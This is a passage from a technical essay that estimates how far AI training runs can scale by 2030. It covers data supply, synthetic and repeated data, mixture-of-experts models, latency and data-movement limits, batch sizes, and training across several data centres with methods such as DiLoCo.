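Epoch AI writes that visual data would allow runs ten times as large as text alone would. At its central rate, however, images and video together add only about as much data as the text, which makes the largest run about 3.5 times as large. Audio adds little, at 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

The final 80% interval is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in the article's summary, and 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion in its main text. The main-text interval matches the published compute range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Because compute scales with the square of the number of tokens, a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a more than 2,500-fold range in compute. The conversion rate alone varies 145-fold, and the amount of data, the share that survives filtering and the number of passes are also uncertain.

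Epoch AI's example for the top of the range rests on assumptions that are all generous. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If that stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80%, and the developer trains on the remainder ten times, the result is about 20 quadrillion tokens.

These estimates treat a visual token as equal to a text token, which is doubtful if the aim is better reasoning or writing. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of visual content across a range of model sizes. Training on images barely changed performance on pure text, while its benefit for tasks involving images grew with compute. The full training set had only 325 billion tokens, but the result suggests that images can't make up for missing text. If so, the limit for abilities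 that depend on text would stay close to the text-only estimate.

### Synthetic data

A developer could also have AI models write the training data. The main argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model can write many programs for the same task, and the developer can keep those that pass the tests. A similar method works in mathematics, and Epoch AI thought AI reviewers might extend it to essays or research papers.

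The compute needed to generate synthetic data looks manageable. Suppose a developer uses an existing model with N parameters to write data for a new model trained with ten times the compute. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP. Writing a token normally takes 2N FLOP, but to match the new model's quality, the existing model has to reason step by step, which takes ten times as much compute. Writing each token then takes 20N FLOP, about as much as training on it, so synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed. A developer with only enough chips and power for 2e29 FLOP would have about 1e29 left for training, unless it had generated the data earlier.

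One objection is model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on AI output stop improving or get worse. Imperfect checking also limits how much better the data can get, because some errors go undetected. Epoch AI noted that the benefit of extra computation usually levels off after a 10- to 100-fold increase. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably verify quality in open-ended subjects, and that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language.

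Epoch AI thought synthetic data would probably help, but left it out of the 2024 estimate because the research was new and the evidence mixed. Including it could only have raised the data limit, possibly far enough that data no longer limited training. Epoch AI gave it more weight in its 2025 report because many people in the field believed the newest models relied on it heavily. According to that report, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is 37 trillion a year, about as much as the indexed web gains at 7% growth.

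Developers also use AI to get more training value from each human-written document. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model rephrase factual text and rewrite mathematics as study notes before training Kimi K2. The rewritten text adds less than new text would.

### Repeating the same data

Recent research suggests that five passes over the same text are worth less than five times as much fresh text. A formula that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 describes the diminishing returns:

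effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*)))

The constant R* measures how long repeating training data stays useful. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimated R* at 4.4 for ordinary models. At that value, five passes over a dataset help only as much as one pass over 3.6 times as much fresh data. Epoch AI's 500 trillion tokens would shrink to 360 trillion, and the text-only limit for 2024 would fall by half, to 4e28 FLOP.

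Wu and colleagues also tested a method that keeps many of a model's connections at zero during training and regularly changes which ones are active. With half the connections at zero, R* rose to 6.9, which would raise the limit back to 5e28 FLOP. But they used at most 2.6 billion unique tokens, far fewer than the 100 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate.

The formula also does not account for overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and gets worse on new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a model with 300 million parameters first fell and then rose as it trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra pass over the data does more damage than the last, and that the damage is greater for larger models. It also reports that much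 stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the effect by about 70%.

Lovelace and colleagues nevertheless found that, beyond a certain point, extra compute was better used on a larger model than on more repetition. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gave a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, but they got clearly better results with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes.

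The data limit is therefore less strict than the power or chip limit. A developer with 500 trillion tokens could use 2e29 FLOP by training a model with 67 trillion parameters instead of the recommended 25 trillion. The model would have only 7.5 tokens per parameter, so the extra compute would improve it less than it would with more data. Epoch AI calculated from the Chinchilla formula that developers could go up to 3,000 times beyond the recommended balance of parameters to tokens before extra compute became ten times less effective. That calculation ignores overfitting, but the 67-trillion-parameter model would be only 2.7 times beyond the recommended balance.

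Another way to use extra compute on fixed data is to train several models and combine their predictions. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) calls this promising. Ensembling would also raise the limit, although it would spread the compute over several models.

### Sparse models need more tokens

Mixture-of-experts models lower the limit. Only their active parameters count towards training compute, so the estimate has to replace the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter with the higher number of tokens per active parameter.

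*Slowdown After 2028*, which also projects a data shortage around that year, cites measurements from January 2025. A model that activates one in eight of its parameters needed about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that activates one in 32 needed about 6 times as many. The essay multiplies these figures by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found for Llama 3, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. The table shows the largest run for each ratio, assuming 22 tokens per image or second of video.

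| Data stock | 20 tokens per active parameter | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2024 | 8e28 FLOP | 1.3e28 FLOP | 6e27 FLOP |
| Text, 2030 | 1.7e29 FLOP | 2.8e28 FLOP | 1.4e28 FLOP |
| Text, images and video, 2030 | 6e29 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |

With either of the higher ratios, even the combined stock for 2030 is too small for a 2e29 FLOP training run. Epoch AI left these models out of its 2024 estimate because researchers understood their scaling poorly.

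The ratios may not hold for very large runs. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 experiments and used it to calculate the best balance of parameters and tokens for several compute budgets. At 1e20 FLOP, a model with 32 experts needed 6.5 times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, but at 1e22 FLOP it needed only 2.4 times as many. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would disappear before 1e24 FLOP, far below the scale of a 2030 run.

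Developers are still moving towards sparser models. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that, within the range they tested, sparser models reached a lower loss for a given amount of compute, although the sparsest ran less efficiently on real hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 480 per active parameter, though Moonshot may have chosen a high ratio partly to make the model cheap to run. Its successor, Kimi K3, activates less than 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

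### Training on tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs much less human data than pre-training because the model generates most of the text itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate that training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions of generated ones. If half of a 2e29 FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, pre-training would need about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. The same stock of data therefore allows a larger run as the share of reinforcement learning grows.

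The developer needs many tasks whose answers software can check. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains how Moonshot produces these automatically. Software combines pieces of knowledge into new tasks, such as repairing a program or changing a database, and the model attempts them inside a small virtual machine. A checker then inspects the result, for example by running the program's tests. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts the number of these virtual machines at 51 million.

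It is less clear how far such training can replace pre-training. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a study in which reinforcement learning helped models solve more problems on the first few attempts, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the test). This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If so, the stock of text would still limit progress. However, the study covered only short training runs, of up to 450 steps, and Moonshot has since used the method on a far larger scale. Kimi K3 does best at programming and other tasks that software can check. It is less impressive in ordinary conversation and general writing, where human text is harder to replace.

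## Calculated limits from data movement and delay

A developer can add chips, electricity and data, but the chips still have to process batches one after another. Each batch must go through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. In a very large run, many chips share each layer, so they must exchange results before the next layer can begin.

Adding chips gives each one a smaller piece of every layer, which it finishes sooner, but a message between chips takes as long as before. Once the chips spend most of each step waiting for messages, extra chips no longer speed up the run. A run reaches the latency wall when these delays alone fill all the available time:

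delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches = length of the run

### The 2024 latency calculation

For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed a nine-month training run and batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured batch size for GPT-4. It estimated the number of layers from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, in which depth grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.27. By this rule, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 120 layers and one with 700 trillion has about 900.

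Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) on an Nvidia A100, and combining the results within an eight-chip server takes another 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications in a row, and the calculation passes through it twice, so the delay per layer is 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI used 120. The largest model that fits into nine months then has just under 700 trillion parameters:

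120 microseconds × 890 layers × 220 million batches ≈ 23.5 million seconds

With 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the projected run.

A cluster that large couldn't keep all of this communication within individual servers. Epoch AI's example has 300 million H100s, with 2,000 chips sharing each multiplication. Each exchange of results involves about 16 servers, and in a standard network the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers. One multiplication and exchange takes about 50 microseconds, which adds up to 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. This limit assumes that all the chips are in one place, and messages between distant sites would take far longer.

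The count of eight delays per layer may be too high. The appendix to the same analysis gives a count of four, which would roughly triple either limit.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP is well below the calculated limit. The model would have 41 trillion parameters and about 420 layers, and would train on 14 million batches. At 400 microseconds per layer for each batch, the delays would total just under four weeks.

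### Why batches can't keep growing

Larger batches would raise the limit on training run size, because the same data would be processed in fewer steps. The chips use each batch to estimate which change to the parameters would reduce the model's errors. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, but beyond the critical batch size the estimate is already good enough that more examples add little.

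Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2018. To reach a given loss, a run needs:

data = minimum data × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Data, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
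| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Going from the critical batch size to ten times that size nearly halves the number of steps, but takes 5.5 times as much data and compute.

The critical batch size probably grows as models improve. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph argue in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that when a model makes few errors, finding the remaining ones takes more examples. Under Chinchilla scaling, their reasoning implies that the critical batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, though they call this a conjecture.

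If batches grow at that rate, a model twice as large takes about 1.9 times as long to train at the latency limit, compared with 2.4 times with a fixed batch size. Epoch AI built this growth into its final latency range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. With batches fixed at 60 million tokens, its range was 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP, which has almost the same midpoint on a log scale. The ranges therefore don't show the increase of about a factor of ten that Epoch AI says growing batches would bring to the latency limit.

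Developers could also shorten the delays. Direct connections between all the servers would remove the logarithmic growth but would make the network more complicated. Meta says that its modified version of Nvidia's communication software saves tens of microseconds per exchange. Models with fewer layers would also help. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from finished models with little harm, but this doesn't show that developers could leave those layers out from the start.

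### When moving data takes longer than calculating

Chips also need time to move data, so they can become inefficient long before delays take up the whole training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this movement within and between chips.

Within a chip, the limit is how fast data can be fetched from memory, known as the memory wall. When square matrices are multiplied, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their width, but the data to fetch grows only with the square. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and the fetching take equal time when the matrices are about 900 wide. With narrower matrices, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly. Spreading a training run over more chips splits the matrices into smaller pieces, which brings every chip closer to this limit.

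Communication between chips depends on how the developer divides the work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 chips. Its developers divided each batch among 64 copies of the model, divided each copy into 8 successive groups of layers, and split the matrices in each layer across 8 chips (64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096). The copies must combine their updates once per batch. Chips that share a layer must exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers link them with the fastest connections. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can also put different experts on different chips.

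Each of these methods has a drawback that grows as developers rely on it more. For example, chips that hold later layers sit idle until the earlier layers finish. To reduce this idle time, developers split each batch into small portions. With 8 groups of layers, the chips are idle 87.5% of the time if the batch is sent as one portion, and 18% if it is split into 32. But smaller portions mean smaller matrices, so the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. Newer schedules can remove the idle time between layers, but they also need many portions.

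Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches the possible combinations for the smallest cluster able to finish a given run in three months. They counted a run as efficient if its chips reached at least 80% of the utilisation that a single chip can sustain. On H100s, the largest efficient run was about 2e28 FLOP for ordinary models and 7e28 for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for ordinary models was slightly higher on the older A100, at 3e28, because the H100's arithmetic speed had increased more than its memory and network speeds.

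They also calculated that delays make a three-month run larger than about 2e31 FLOP impossible with any number of chips. This limit is higher than Epoch AI's 7e30, even though it is for a run a third as long, with batches a fifteenth of the size, at 4 million tokens. The main reason is that they assume only about 120 layers and 36 microseconds per layer, so the delays for one batch add up to about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's figure. They expect batch sizes and the number of layers both to increase in practice, with effects that roughly cancel.

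Their formulas square most of the inputs, so modest errors in those inputs change the results a lot. They warn that the limits they derive from delays could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. The simulation also ignores chip failures, which makes its results somewhat optimistic.

### Why 2e28 and 2e29 can both be right

In August 2024, Epoch AI called a training run of 2e29 FLOP likely feasible. A few months later, one of its researchers estimated that training stops being efficient at a tenth of that size. The two estimates are compatible because a run can be feasible without being efficient.

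Much of the gap comes from run length. The 2e28 limit is for three months, while the feasibility estimate allows two to nine. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the efficient limit grows with the square of the run's length, because both the model and its training data can grow in proportion to the time available. Six months would raise the limit to 8e28 FLOP and nine months to 1.8e29, nearly the projected size, without any change in hardware. (Developers have other reasons to avoid very long runs.)

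The estimates also assume different hardware. The lower one uses H100s in servers of eight, while the 2030 projection assumes chips several times faster. With faster chips, fewer have to communicate, but comparing the A100 and H100 shows that this isn't enough if memory and networks fall behind.

Efficiency starts to fall at 2e28 FLOP, but a developer can go past that by using more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall typically with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips once data movement is the bottleneck. This allows a rough estimate for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP on H100s, which needs ten times the speed of a 2e28 run. The model would have 3.2 times as many parameters, so about 3.2 times as many chips could work on it efficiently. Getting the remaining factor of 3.2 in speed would take another 4.6 to 5.6 times as many chips. In total, the run would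 need 15 to 18 times as many chips instead of 10, and utilisation would fall from, say, 40% to between 22% and 27%.

That would be expensive, but possible. The extra chips would also need power, so poor efficiency would make Epoch AI's tightest limit tighter still.

### Larger groups of chips

Hardware has improved since these estimates. Nvidia's NVL72 systems use NVLink, the company's fastest type of link, to connect 72 chips, while a standard H100 server connects 8. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several hypothetical improvements of this kind, again for three-month runs.

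| Hardware | Efficient limit, ordinary models (FLOP) | Efficient limit, mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink between all chips | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink between all chips and delays ten times shorter | 5e31 | 1e32 |

Groups of 72 fall between the first and third rows, which suggests an efficient limit of 2e28 to 4e29 FLOP for ordinary models. The limit also depends on whether the memory and links of newer chips have improved as fast as their arithmetic speed. The last row is perhaps unrealistic, and money would probably run out first. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of just 1e30 FLOP would have cost over $1 trillion.

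Larger groups of chips raise the latency wall much less. In Epoch AI's formula, replacing 8-chip servers with 72-chip ones cuts the delay for each multiplication from about 50 microseconds to 42, which would raise the limit from 7e30 to about 1e31 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

### Newer measurements of batch size

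Research on batch sizes could raise both limits substantially. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters for *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on model size. It grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens (exponent 0.47). Because data and parameters grow together under the Chinchilla rule, this is faster than the growth Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed, which was with the cube root of model size.

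When Epoch AI put this result into the data-movement model, the efficient limit for three-month runs on H100s rose from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP. The latency wall would also rise, from 7e30 to about 1e33 FLOP for a nine-month run with a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, although a cluster that large would have somewhat longer delays.

Bergsma and colleagues used a different training method and a different definition of the critical batch size, but found almost the same exponent, 0.46, and again no dependence on model size. This supports the square-root pattern fairly strongly, at least at the scales researchers have tested. One of the larger test runs in Bergsma's study used about 100 billion tokens, and the projected run would use 8,000 times as many.

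Extrapolations over that distance can disagree widely. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several published formulas for the optimal batch size, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. These include one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one called Step-Law. The table shows their results for 820 trillion tokens, along with the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues.

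| Formula | Quantity | Batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | 32 million, for texts of 2,048 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 180 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal | 180 million |
| Step-Law | Optimal | 190 million |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 1.6 billion |

Schaipp's formula and Step-Law agree partly because both come from the same set of training runs. The DeepSeek figure is 50 times the lowest one, so these formulas can't determine the latency wall with any precision. But even the lowest figure is enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP. With batches of 32 million tokens and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, the delays would total about seven weeks.

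Schaipp also finds that developers can deviate somewhat from the optimal batch size. The largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of the compute is roughly four times the smallest.

One result fits less well with steady growth in the critical batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements during the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. If it stayed level in much longer runs, more data would not allow much larger batches. However, these measurements track changes within a run, while Zhang et al. and Bergsma et al. compared whole runs of different lengths, so the results may not conflict.

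The OLMo measurements also led to a practical method of starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original in 43% fewer steps. If the same reduction were possible in a very large run, it would raise Epoch AI's latency limit about 2.4-fold.

A different optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters after each batch, may also allow larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens. The model reached a lower loss with the Muon optimizer than with the standard AdamW, even though the Muon run used batches twice as large. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, doubling the batch size without adding layers quadruples the efficient limit.

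It is less clear how much of Muon's advantage comes from a larger critical batch size. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that Muon's critical batch size was "comparable to or larger than" AdamW's in tests on a model with 320 million parameters. According to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), researchers often read the critical batch size from a bend in a graph, which can be misleading.

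Training on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends takes more steps if the batch size is fixed, which would bring the latency wall closer. But if the batch size grows with the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues found, a 2e29 FLOP run with 120 tokens per parameter would need only about a quarter more sequential layer computations over the whole run than one with 20.

Large batches still require extra data. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues use the point where it needs twice the minimum. For a model that would need 820 trillion tokens with small batches, training at these points would take an extra 160 trillion or 820 trillion tokens, respectively.

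## Training one model across several sites

If distant data centres could not train a single model together, power would limit training runs to a much smaller size. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the largest run that power would allow is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP for a national network and 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP for a single campus, so the geometric midpoint would fall from 2e29 to about 5e28 FLOP. If the single-campus estimate also follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of having enough power for a 2e29 FLOP run would fall from about one in two to one in six.

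### What the sites exchange

Most designs for multi-site training use data parallelism, which puts a copy of the model at each site and divides each batch among the copies. Each site calculates a gradient, the list of changes to the parameters, from its share of the batch. The sites then add up their gradients, a step called all-reduce, and every copy gets the same update. The sites need to exchange data only once per batch, far less often than chips that share a layer.

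If every site sent its gradient to one central site, the traffic would overload that site's links. A ring all-reduce avoids this. In a ring of four sites, for example, each site cuts its gradient into four pieces. Each site sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that piece and passes the sum on. After three stages, each site holds the finished total for a different piece. Three more stages carry these totals around the ring until every site has all four.

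Each site has then sent six quarters, or one and a half copies of the gradient. With more sites this rises towards two copies but never exceeds it, so a longer list of sites hardly adds to the traffic on any one link. The time for each update is:

time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth + 2 × delay around the ring

### Delay between sites

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumes a ring of 11,000 km that connects all the main US data centre regions, which is deliberately pessimistic. One trip around it takes 55 milliseconds (ms), and an all-reduce needs two, or 110 ms. If a 300-day run did nothing but wait for these signals, it could fit in:

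25.9 million seconds ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million updates

With batches of 60 million tokens, the model would see 1.4e16 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for:

0.3 × (1.4e16)² ≈ 6e31 FLOP

This is 300 times the projected run. Over its 14 million updates, the projected run would lose two and a half weeks to delays between sites and almost four weeks to delays inside the data centres, so distance is a smaller problem than the number of layers.

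### Bandwidth between sites

Bandwidth is a tighter limit, because a gradient is as large as the model itself. Epoch AI starts with a single Marvell switch that handles 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second, or 51.2 Tbps. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and 8 bits for each, the transmission takes:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 ÷ 51.2 trillion = 5 seconds

A 300-day run could then complete about 5 million updates and process 300 trillion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size under the Chinchilla scaling law. It would use about 3e28 FLOP, less than a sixth of the compute in the projected run.

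When transmission takes much longer than the delay, the calculation reduces to a simple rule (for 8-bit gradients and 20 tokens per parameter):

training compute ≈ 0.375 × bandwidth × run length × batch size

Ten times the bandwidth therefore allows ten times the compute. A 300-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 340 Tbps, which would take seven of the switches.

Epoch AI expected much more than that by 2030, estimating 4 to 20 petabits (thousand trillion bits) per second. It inferred from Google's network between data centres that 8 to 32 switches could serve each pair of sites, and switches had been getting 1.4 to 1.6 times faster each year. For a 300-day run with batches of 60 million tokens, the full formula gives about 2e30 FLOP at the low end and 8e30 at the high end. The published interval of 3e29 to 2e31 is wider, presumably because the simulation also varies the other inputs.

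These limits are generous because they allow transmission to take up the whole run, which works only if the chips can keep calculating in the meantime. Developers can overlap the two to some extent, since the gradients for the last layers are ready before the others, but a practical design needs more bandwidth than the limits imply.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a design that places data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects the sites with 4,800 km of fibre. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of its potential annual output because it runs only when local demand peaks. Together the sites could supply just over 10 GW.

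That is enough for 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform 5e28 FLOP. The total is well below 2e29 because the design uses chips that were already on sale, the run is short and utilisation is low.

The example model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million updates, so the chips have 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted synchronisation to add no more than 5%, or about 240 ms, to each update.

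The design uses a ring that sends data in both directions at once, so it needs only one trip and one copy of the gradient per link in each direction. The trip takes 24 ms. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits, and a 6 Pbps link carries it in about 190 ms. The total is about 220 ms, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

A link of 6 Pbps is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is still cheap by the standards of AI data centres:

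| Part of the project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Optical switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

Epoch AI's weakest assumption is the batch size. It based its figure of 1.1 billion tokens on the critical batch size that Bergsma and colleagues measured in much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per batch. At that size, the chips would calculate each update in only 0.27 seconds, and synchronisation would make the run about 80% longer unless it overlapped with the calculation. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 270 million tokens for this much data, which would make the run 19% longer.

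A developer could cut the 19% to under 8% by tripling the bandwidth to 18 Pbps. This would bring the network's cost to around $700 million, still less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. The servers at the smallest site can send and receive 44 Pbps in total, so they could only just handle two such links.

If the projected run of 2e29 FLOP follows the Chinchilla rule, its model would have 41 trillion parameters, compared with 72 trillion in Epoch AI's example, and would be easier to synchronise. Synchronising each update over the same 6 Pbps network would take about 130 ms. This would add 4% to the length of a six-month run with batches of 180 million tokens, or 12% with batches of 60 million. Neither increase would change the power limit much.

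All of this depends on dedicated fibre. On ordinary rented cloud capacity, data parallelism slows down sharply between regions, according to an analysis cited in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026). The paper also cites measurements in which data transfer fees exceeded the cost of the machines.

### Synchronising less often

Sites can also make do with slower links if they exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All sites start with the same parameters. Each then takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data, often 30 to 500, without contacting the others. At the end, each site works out how far its parameters have moved:

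change = parameters at the last synchronisation − parameters now

The sites average their changes and apply the result to the shared model in an "outer update". This update has momentum, meaning it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates, and it produces a much better model than simply averaging the parameters. Every site then copies the new model and starts again. With 30 local steps per round, the sites exchange a thirtieth as much data as they would if they synchronized after every step.

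The drawback is that the copies drift apart between synchronisations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 30 local steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
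| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger, though I would not extrapolate the trend with model size very far.

With four copies, the penalty was slightly higher at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion, although Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for both sizes instead of tuning them.

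Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, making up the 1.1% higher loss with eight copies would take about a quarter more compute, according to the fit in the same paper. The outer update also improves training when there is only one copy, which hides part of the penalty from splitting. Taking this into account, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continues, 23 sites would divide it by about 1.8, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained with 1.1e29 FLOP on one site. With 10,000 participants, the factor would be 6.

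In return, the sites need far less bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model at 26 seconds per step. To keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 324 billion bits per second (Gbps), while DiLoCo with 100 local steps between synchronisations needed 34 Gbps. They also found that larger models tolerate longer gaps between synchronisations. The best batch size roughly doubled when they went from one copy of the model to eight, which would help with the latency wall.

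In the original DiLoCo, all sites stop and exchange the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends it in fragments while training continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with approximate mixing between sites, and in tests on models with up to a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to that with exact synchronisation. Other work reduces the penalty for adding copies of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that with eight copies, two variants, MuLoCo and IsoLoCo, each reached a loss more than 2% below DiLoCo's. That improvement is about as large as the whole penalty Charles and colleagues found for small models, but the test model had only 178 million parameters.

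Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to fragments from groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. If one group fails, the others keep training.

Training in decoupled groups could matter even on a single campus, because chips in very large clusters fail so often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates chips that each fail once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In the simulation, ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for eight decoupled groups. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 80%. If chips in 2030 are nine times as fast as an H100, the projected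 run would need almost 2 million of them.

Model quality hardly suffered. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests, compared with 69.7% and 59.4% for ordinary training. Without the failures, models of up to 9 billion parameters also had results comparable to those from ordinary training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have. It also gives the method's useful time as 88%, compared with 27% for ordinary training. That baseline can't drop failed chips, so the fairer comparison is with the 58% for a baseline that can.

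### Runs that have used several sites

Developers have trained frontier models in more than one data centre since at least 2023, but they rarely say how far apart the buildings were.

| Run | Year | Size | Sites | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | about 5e25 FLOP | Several data centres | Not disclosed |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 participants | Worldwide |
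| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Not disclosed | Several data centres | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP (estimate) | Probably 2 to 4 buildings | Nearby |
| Nvidia test | 2025 | 340 billion parameters | 2 data centres | 1,000 km |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 2026 | 12 billion parameters | 4 US regions | Not disclosed |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion parameters | Changing group of participants | Open internet |

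For Gemini Ultra, Google used ordinary synchronous data parallelism. According to *multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 TPU chips held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronised within and between data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies GPT-4.5 as a training run by one company across many sites, citing OpenAI.

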